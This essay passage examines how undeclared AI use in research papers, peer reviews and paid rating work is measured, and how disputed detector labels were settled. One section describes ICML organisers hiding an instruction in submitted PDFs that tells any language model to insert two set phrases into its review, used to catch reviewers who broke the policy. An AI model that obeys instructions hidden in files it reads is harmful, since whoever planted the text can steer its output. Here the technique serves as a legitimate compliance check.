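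Review is the hardest to record well. The time between opening a plan and approving it can reveal that the manager didn't read it all, since nobody can read 30 emails in two seconds. But a long delay may only mean that the manager was doing something else. The company could occasionally insert a plan with an obvious mistake and see whether the manager notices, as long as the system prevents the agent from carrying it out. This would test whether the manager usually checks plans before approving them, but it couldn't establish what the manager was thinking when they approved the four suspensions.

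## Declared AI use compared with independent estimates

A log can't show what the manager was thinking when they approved the four suspensions, but the company could ask. Scientific publishing offers a good test of how well asking works, because many journals require authors to declare their use of AI, and researchers can check the same papers for signs of it.

A declaration works like a detector with its own error rates. It misses AI use when an author stays silent, and it gives a false positive when an author declares help they didn't have. Hardly anyone has a reason to invent such help, so roughly:

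share declaring AI = share using AI × share of users who declare it

Overcounting mostly happens when researchers treat every statement about AI as an admission of using it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports a manual review of 150 AI statements in scientific papers, which found that 11% reported no use of AI tools. Counting all 150 as AI use would make the total about an eighth too high. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) avoids counting papers that only discuss or cite language models. These errors are fairly easy to fix, but undercounting is much larger and harder to correct.

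### Undeclared use in the same papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields. About 70% had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. From word frequencies in 5.2 million papers, He and Bu estimated that AI writing had grown about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Of 75,172 full texts published since 2023, only 76 declared AI help with writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimated that in that quarter 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that declared it. That implies AI use in roughly 17% of papers.

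Two-thirds of the papers with declarations appeared in journals with a policy. Since about 70% of the journals had one, this is close to what one would expect if the policies made no difference. (It is only a rough comparison, because journals vary in size and some of the policies may have been very new.)

The ratio of 40 to 1 probably exaggerates how many authors hid their use of AI. He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals collect them in a separate section, in cover letters or through the submission system. Their estimate also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and authors who used AI only to polish their text may not have had to declare it.

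The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) had access to what authors declared on submission. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) describes running a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to AACR journals. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT, so false positives explain very little of the 2024 figure. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a Nature report that under 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although disclosure was required.

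In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of the abstracts in 7,177 submissions, but only 9% of all submissions included a declaration of AI use. At least three-quarters of the flagged submissions therefore had no declaration.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, compared declared AI use with a detector's results for 7,251 articles in the journal JAMA Network Open. The detector flagged 195 articles, while only 15 included a declaration that AI had helped with the writing. Six articles were in both groups, so the detector missed nine of the 15 with declared use.

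Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area. If the detector catches 40% of all AI-assisted articles, as it did of the declared ones, then its 195 flags mean there are about 490 in total, or 7% of the articles. This estimate is very uncertain because, with only 15 declared articles, the detector's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%, which gives a total between about 290 and 1,200. Some flags must also be wrong, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots were popular. And authors who declare AI may use it differently from those who don't. Wolfrath and colleagues sensibly chose not to calibrate the detector with so few declarations.

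### Why declaration rates differ

Other studies report far higher rates. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 49 medical journals run by BMJ Group (*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*), and Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues examined 13 journals in the JAMA Network (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) studied two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*). Abrishami (2026) counted mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

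| Papers | What counted as a declaration | Share declaring AI |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA Network Open, published January 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | Writing help from a named model, in the acknowledgments | 0.2% |
| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Writing help, in the methods or acknowledgments | 0.43% |
| Engineering journals, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Writing help, in the full text | 3.7% |
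| JAMA Network submissions, May 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Answer to a required question | 4.2% |
| BMJ Group submissions, April to November 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Answer to a required question | 5.7% |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 (Abrishami) | Acknowledgment of AI use | 25% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Disclosure statement | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submitted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Disclosure statement | 64% |

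Some of this variation comes from how journals ask about AI use. In Cokyasar's engineering sample, four in five disclosures came from a single publisher, which asks for a separate declaration. Even at one journal, the measured rate depends heavily on the method of counting. Authors declared AI use in about 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network Open, roughly 20 times the rate Wolfrath and colleagues found in its published articles. The Wolfrath count began before ChatGPT existed and left out help with code and figures, which explains part of the difference.

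Requiring researchers to answer a question about AI use doesn't guarantee that they will answer honestly. Perlis told MedPage Today (2026) that AI use is "absolutely underreported". AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, but those surveys weren't about particular manuscripts. A researcher who uses a chatbot for one paper in ten could truthfully report AI use in a survey while declaring none for the other nine papers.

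None of these studies randomly assigned authors to different forms, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between medicine and computer science comes from the question and how much from the researchers' habits or attitudes.

### Mathematics

Abrishami found declarations of AI use in 4% of mathematics preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

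The rise in declared use could reflect more use, more openness or both. If AI use had stayed at half of mathematicians' papers from April to August, the share of users declaring it would have risen from 8% to 50%. If users had been no more open about it in August than in April, use would have had to increase sixfold.

Both probably increased. Models became much better at research mathematics, while the Leiden Declaration, published in June, called on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. It had the backing of the International Mathematical Union, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. The preprint server arXiv also requires authors to state their AI use, as RMF24 reports in *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*

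For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. Fifty-three declared AI help with the mathematics, eight declared only other uses such as language editing, and six stated that the authors had used no AI. The other 85 had no statement. If all the statements were true, between 40% and 96% of the papers involved AI. De Bie emailed every paper's authors and had received 33 replies at the time of writing, including several promises to add a statement.

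In mathematics, declarations can reveal AI use that a detector misses. The detector company unslop (2026) ran its detector on the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers and flagged about a third of new ones, but in mathematics the share stayed close to 0.7%. The company acknowledges that its detector may not work well on proofs. Even a perfect detector of AI wording would miss a proof that a model found and a mathematician wrote up.

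### What it costs to disclose

Many researchers fear that admitting AI use will count against them. *The Disclosure Tax*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes mathematicians who use AI daily and recommend it to colleagues but hesitate to mention it in a paper. The fear has some basis. He and Bu cite work by Schilke and Reimann on how disclosing AI use erodes trust. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) summarises experiments in which readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. In one of them, the label "AI-generated" did harm mainly when readers took it to mean that the text was fully automated.

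Readers don't always penalise declared AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated abstracts with different declared amounts of AI help. Readers rated human-written abstracts edited by a model highest for clarity, and wholly AI-written ones lowest for quality and trust. They speculated about the origin of abstracts that had no disclosure. Declaring light editing may therefore help an author whose readers already suspect AI.

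Evidence about how reviewers treat AI text is less relevant, because it concerns the writing itself. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were more likely to reject manuscripts before peer review if they contained AI-generated text, but those manuscripts may have been worse. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* mentions another study in which decisions to accept scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had generated them.

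Even a small penalty for declaring AI use can tempt authors to hide it. Suppose an author expects a 25% chance of acceptance without a declaration and 22% with one, and the journal rejects any paper whose authors it catches hiding AI use. Hiding it gives the author a better chance of acceptance unless the journal catches at least 12% of those who do so. Kretschmer (2026), who reviewed papers for SODA, a leading algorithms conference, reports in *On AI Disclosures* that authors who broke the conference's disclosure rule rarely faced discipline.

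If the penalty for declaring AI use grows with the AI's role, the authors who used it most have the strongest reason not to declare it. Declarations would then understate both how many authors use AI and how heavily they use it. The medical data are consistent with this, since 87% of the BMJ authors who declared AI use said they had used it to improve their writing. But that may be the most common use anyway, so the figure doesn't prove that heavier users are failing to declare it.

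The incentive can also reverse as declarations become common. A declaration stands out when 4% of papers mention AI, but once half do, readers may start to wonder whether the others used it without saying so.

### What "used AI" covers

Authors also stay silent because they disagree about what needs declaring. The JAMA Network asks whether AI helped to create or edit a manuscript, so an author who used it only to correct grammar can end up answering yes. Many publishers exempt copy-editing, but Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, argues that "light editing" has no clear boundaries and that publishers should stop exempting it. Glynn also rejects the suggestion that authors stay silent out of caution, and calls their silence "a lie" (Bradford reports both remarks in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). That seems fair if an author had a chatbot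 write the discussion section, but too harsh if the author believed the exemption applied.

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. On average, the respondents rated disclosure as usually necessary when AI proposed hypotheses or helped to develop theories, and rarely necessary when it made a paper more readable. They also thought disclosure was more necessary when the person had contributed little. But authors at the two conferences most often declared using AI to polish text and edit code. A high declaration rate like ICLR's may therefore be poor evidence of whether people or AI did the research.

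The table shows how three authors might truthfully answer three kinds of form.

| How the author used a chatbot | "Did you use AI?" | "Did AI write any text, apart from copy-editing?" | Task-by-task form |
|---|---|---|---|
| It corrected the grammar | Yes | No | Language editing |
| It drafted the text from the author's argument | Yes | Yes | Drafting |
| It supplied the argument, and the author wrote every word | Yes | No | Developing the argument |

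The yes-or-no question treats all three alike, while the question about text groups the author who borrowed an argument with the one who fixed some commas. Only the task-by-task form distinguishes all three. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend specifying whether disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional for each task, and giving authors a template for the details.

More detailed disclosures take more effort to write, and authors may respond by copying a standard paragraph. Some publishers encourage vagueness. The computing society ACM offers an example statement that ChatGPT generated sections of the work "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc.", which could describe almost anything. Kretschmer calls SODA's disclosure rule "effectively useless" because few authors gave enough detail to help reviewers.

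Proposals differ on which details authors should declare. De Bie wants authors to name the model, the theorem or section it worked on, and whether it was used to explore, prove or check. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) prefers to describe what the tool did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. A description of the task is more useful than the product's name for establishing who contributed what.

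### What only the author can report

The best argument for declarations is that they can cover help that leaves no trace in the text. One mathematician told De Bie that AI had found a link they had not noticed between their PhD thesis and another of their papers. A chat log might reveal that, but only if the author had kept it and was willing to share it. However, authors can be wrong about where an idea came from, particularly after a long conversation with a chatbot, so an honest declaration isn't always accurate.

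Declarations can also make someone answerable for the result. One group of SODA authors admitted, after reviewers had spent time on their paper, that a model had written all of it and that they had never read it. If the submission form had required them to confirm that they had checked the proofs, they would have had to either read the paper or lie. Yet 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones included no acceptance of responsibility.

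De Bie's advice to state explicitly when no AI was used would help for the same reason. An author who says nothing may have used no AI, forgotten to declare it, or thought the use too minor to mention. A false denial is much harder to excuse, so a journal that later finds a chat log has better grounds to act.

In the opening example, a task-by-task form could record that a chatbot chose the answer and the rater reworded its reasons. But the rater is unlikely to admit this if it means losing the job. A company that wants honest answers could pay the full rate for ratings made with declared AI help and store them separately, but raters would then have less reason to do the work themselves.

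## Disputed labels and how they were settled

Published disputes over AI detector results show which evidence persuades people, but they don't show how often labels are wrong. Most correct flags are never disputed, and many wrong ones also go undisputed because the person gives up, has too little at stake or never hears about the flag. A university that has overturned five accusations may therefore have made only those five mistakes or many more. Journalists also have good reason to prefer stories about people who seem innocent.

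### Two edit histories

In 2023 a professor at the University of California, Davis, accused a student, William Quarterman, of using ChatGPT on a history exam, citing a result from GPTZero. Quarterman denied it and produced the log of his changes in a Google Doc. EdSurge reports that this was enough to clear him.

The log was better evidence than the detector's result because it recorded how this particular answer came about. It wasn't conclusive, because he could have retyped a chatbot's answer. EdSurge notes that people who work on academic integrity point out that a dismissed charge means only that nobody proved misconduct.

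Similar evidence did not help "Mark", an Ohio copywriter, Gizmodo reported in 2024. A detector had given one of his articles a 95% likelihood of being AI-generated. Mark sent the client the timestamped Google Doc in which he had drafted it. He had worked for the client for three years, but he still lost the work and, with it, 90% of his income.

Mark's evidence may have been as good as Quarterman's. The main difference is probably that a university has to justify a finding of misconduct, while a client can stop sending work without giving a reason.

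### A ghostwriter's sample

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, from October 2026, describes an unresolved dispute. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a client who wanted help with a book proposal. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw answered that she had written it all herself, but she didn't press the point because the job was minor.

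The client paid for the samples and hired someone else. She told NPR that she had screened McGraw's work for AI but had based her decision on experience and fit, not the flags. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Both may be sincere, because a client who has some suspicion that a writer uses AI may also find that writer a poorer fit. The case is weak evidence that a detector lost someone work, though it may be a good example of a false positive.

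McGraw had no easy way to prove that the label was wrong. The science blogger Janelle Shane did when a detector rated a passage from her book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence, because the book came out in 2019, long before ChatGPT. (Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, told NPR that language models find text from their training data unusually predictable, which can mislead detectors that rely on perplexity.) An early publication date is excellent evidence of human authorship, but it isn't available for recent writing.

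The accusation has also changed how McGraw writes. She now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human.

Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks editors should reject submissions they suspect are machine-written without accusing anyone. This protects writers' reputations and means editors don't have to prove anything, but writers can't respond to a suspicion they never hear about.

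### A court ruling on a 100% score

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported it as AI-generated. Turnitin's AI detector had scored it at 100%, and Oelze thought it didn't sound like Newby or any other student, according to Newsday. Newby said he hadn't used AI. He had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme, and two other detectors had rated it as human-written.

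The university's academic integrity officer upheld the report and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The same officer then refused his appeal. Newby sued, partly because a second offence could have led to expulsion.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. An email that Oelze had sent after the decision undermined the accusation, and the officer hadn't considered the two detector results in Newby's favour. The university had also denied Newby the adviser that its rules promised him, and he had little real opportunity to appeal because his appeal went to the person who made the original decision. Newby's family told Newsday that they had spent six figures on legal costs.

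The court that ruled for Orion Newby in his lawsuit against Adelphi never decided who wrote the disputed essay. New York courts review a private university's discipline only to see whether it acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. CBS News incorrectly reported, in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, that the court had found he did not use AI to cheat.

Neither side had strong evidence about authorship. Two favourable detector results are weak evidence, because detectors can miss a lot of machine-written text. Oelze's email was ambiguous. He wrote that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and he suggested that Newby remind the officer that he disagreed and that the essay "was not written with AI". Oelze may have changed his mind, or he may only have been advising Newby on how to word an objection.

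The tutor was probably the best witness to how the essay was written, but the ruling doesn't mention a statement from them. Oelze questioned Newby in person, but this led to a second dispute, over what Newby had said. Oelze reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, whereas Newby says he had described getting help with grammar from a tutor. Questioning a student can produce good evidence if someone writes down the answers at the time.

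### Contractors who lost work or pay

An admission settled the clearest case in Cox's report on OpenAI's contractors. The contractor, who shared a termination letter, admitted turning to AI for "a little boost", so the label was correct. Another contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Reviewers had judged that these people used AI, but nobody has published how many of those judgements were right.

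The internal document that Cox obtained instructs reviewers not to tell workers why they suspect AI use, because workers could then hide it more easily. This helps to protect the method, but a contractor who hadn't used AI might struggle to show it with nothing specific to rebut.

Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, publishes its own procedure. Contractors run a program that logs their hours and takes a few screenshots an hour. Mercor can respond to misuse of AI by cutting or reversing pay, removing people from projects or suspending their accounts. When it removes hours, Mercor emails the worker the reason. The worker has until the end of the next weekly pay period to dispute the decision by sending the project lead an explanation and any evidence, and Mercor treats its answer as final.

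A worker has even less chance of reversing a removal from a project. Mercor describes these decisions as "conclusive", and its support staff can't overturn them, although the worker can ask the project lead for context. Mercor also warns in its payment rules that anyone whose hours it has to subtract manually should not expect to stay on the project, so someone who wins back two hours' pay may still have lost the job.

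Mercor's pages are also inconsistent about who decides to withhold pay. In its payment rules, Mercor promises that a person always looks at the screenshots and logs first, but in its answers to common questions it says it may deduct some hours "automatically", including for potential AI use. Perhaps software makes the deduction and a person confirms it before payday, but a worker would reasonably want to know whether that is how it works.

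Prolific separates rejecting a submission from excluding it from the analysis, two decisions that many employers combine. A researcher who rejects a submission withholds payment and damages the worker's record, whereas one who only excludes it still pays. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* tells researchers that suspicion alone is not a reason to reject. That rule seems right, because a researcher can protect the data without deciding whether the worker cheated.

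Prolific gives more weight to its own checks. If they give a submission the lowest rating, Prolific recommends rejecting it after a brief manual review. The worker can ask the researcher to reconsider and then use Prolific's dispute process. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells workers that a flag is only a signal for the researcher, but repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban that the support team can't lift or shorten.

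Prolific says honest workers have little to worry about because the checks wrongly flag 0.6% of genuine submissions. This is fair for a single submission, but the workers Sehgal and colleagues studied had made about 1,750 each. If a tenth of those had used the checks, an honest worker would have received about one wrong flag on average, and some would have received several, especially if the checks tend to misjudge the same people.

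### AI-written reviews at two conferences

In late 2025 Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of the peer reviews he received from ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. They were wordy and full of bullet points, and they asked for unusual analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the conference's papers and reviews, and Pangram volunteered, according to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), which reproduces part of a *Nature* article.

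Pangram classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in over half, according to daily.dev. Wrongly flagged human reviews can't explain much of the 21%. Even if Pangram classified 1% of human reviews as fully AI, they would account for fewer than 800 of the roughly 15,900 reviews in that category.

But the label didn't show that the reviewers had broken a rule, because ICLR allowed AI use if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In its first response, ICLR (2025) said it would use detectors only to choose what to check, and would rely on area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews, to find false claims or invented references.

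ICML 2026, another leading conference, had offered a choice of rules. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use language models. Under Policy B, they could use them to understand a paper and polish a review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, both authors and reviewers stated which policy they wanted. The organisers did not assign anyone to Policy A if they strongly preferred Policy B.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then checked compliance. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer reading the paper would not see the instruction, but a chatbot given the file would usually follow it.

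The table compares this with what ICLR did, as described in ICLR's retrospective.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | AI allowed if disclosed | No AI, for reviewers under Policy A |
| Evidence | Two detectors both rated the whole review as AI | Both hidden phrases appeared in the review |
| Human check | Area chairs considered the flag as one aspect of the review's quality | A person inspected every flagged review |
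| Reviews found in breach | No figure given | 795, by 506 reviewers |
| Penalty | Removal from the reviewing pool for repeated poor reviews | Flagged reviews deleted, 497 papers rejected |

Agarwal and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.0001 that they wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A. No style-based detector has an error rate nearly this low. One with a false positive rate of 0.3% would wrongly flag about 120 of 40,000 human-written reviews. The manual inspection dealt with a different error, in which a reviewer noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review.

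This evidence also suited Policy A. The policy banned all use of models, so the organisers didn't need to know how much of a review came from one. They explicitly made no judgement about the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. Under Policy B, the same phrases would have been much weaker evidence of a breach, since a model might have added them while polishing the reviewer's own text.

The 497 rejected papers made up about 2% of submissions and belonged to 398 people who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. Rejection also penalised any co-authors, even if they had followed every rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that this can happen regardless of a paper's merit. A penalty this severe would be very hard to defend if it were based on a detector's score.

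Some reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit the violation. The organisers also corrected their initial report that all 506 flagged reviewers were linked to rejected papers.

The method mostly catches careless reviewers. A reviewer could delete the hidden instruction or reword the result, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period. So the 795 reviews it caught, about 1% of ICML's total, are a minimum. They don't show that AI use was rarer than at ICLR, where Pangram tested for something much broader.

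ICLR rejected papers outright when they cited publications that didn't exist. The software used to find these references made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. Anyone can check whether a publication exists, and citing one that doesn't is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the paper, though it doesn't strictly prove AI use.

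### Who had to prove it

In England and Wales, guidance from the student complaints body, the OIA, puts the burden of proof on the university, so a student does not have to disprove an accusation, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The OIA also asks universities to consider whether suspicion of AI use could reflect bias against the writing style of, for example, a disabled student. In the United States, the law firm Steptoe advises universities not to treat detectors as decisive and to let students challenge their reliability.

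GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists six American cases up to June 2026, of which students had won one, schools had won two and three were pending. In one of the cases that schools won, the University of Minnesota's evidence combined GPTZero with the judgement of academic staff. Every decision so far has been about process, so none is good evidence about whether a detector was right.

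Freelancers and contractors have much less protection. WritersAccess, a freelance platform, warned the journalist Kimberly Gasuras that a detector had flagged her work. She told Gizmodo that she wrote back to defend herself and never got a reply. She began checking her work with other detectors before submitting it, but a few months later the platform suspended her for "excessive use of AI". Some companies offer an appeal. iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity*, for example, invites workers removed during selection to send more information.

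An appeal helps only if the worker has evidence to send. Quarterman could produce an edit history because his software kept one. A rater who types two sentences into a form may have no drafts, no tutor and no other way to show where the opinion came from.

### Disputes about the rule

In other cases, the two sides mainly disagree about what the rules allow. A high school in Hingham, Massachusetts, penalised a student for using Grammarly's AI features in a history assignment without acknowledging it. Turnitin had flagged the work, but the citations alone were enough to reveal the AI use, because they included non-existent books and an author called "Jane Doe", according to The Decoder's *US court ruling backs schools' right to penalize students for AI cheating*.

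A student's parents sued over the D grade he received in an AI cheating case. Yadav (2024) reports in *Parents' Legal Battle Over AI Cheating Backfires* that Judge Paul Levenson found the penalty well within the school's discretion. The ruling only refused an early injunction, so it wasn't a final decision. A more accurate detector would have made little difference, because the dispute was mainly about what the school could punish.

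Grammarly complicates several of these disputes because it both corrects grammar and generates text. Oelze's report treated it as generative AI, so a student who admitted using it could seem to be confessing to AI writing even if they had only used it to fix some commas. Some writers told Gizmodo that platforms had fired them over AI use after requiring them to use Grammarly.

Mercor has a similar problem with chatbots. Its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, but its general guidance lets workers use them to check grammar and lightly refine phrasing, provided the ideas and structure are their own. Workers may not use them to assess the quality of responses. The rater in the opening example broke that rule by asking a chatbot which answer was better. A colleague who chose an answer alone and then had a chatbot tidy the explanation might submit almost the same words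 without breaking the rule. A reviewer couldn't tell the two raters apart from the text, and might not be able to from a screenshot of an open chatbot, but probably could from their chat histories.
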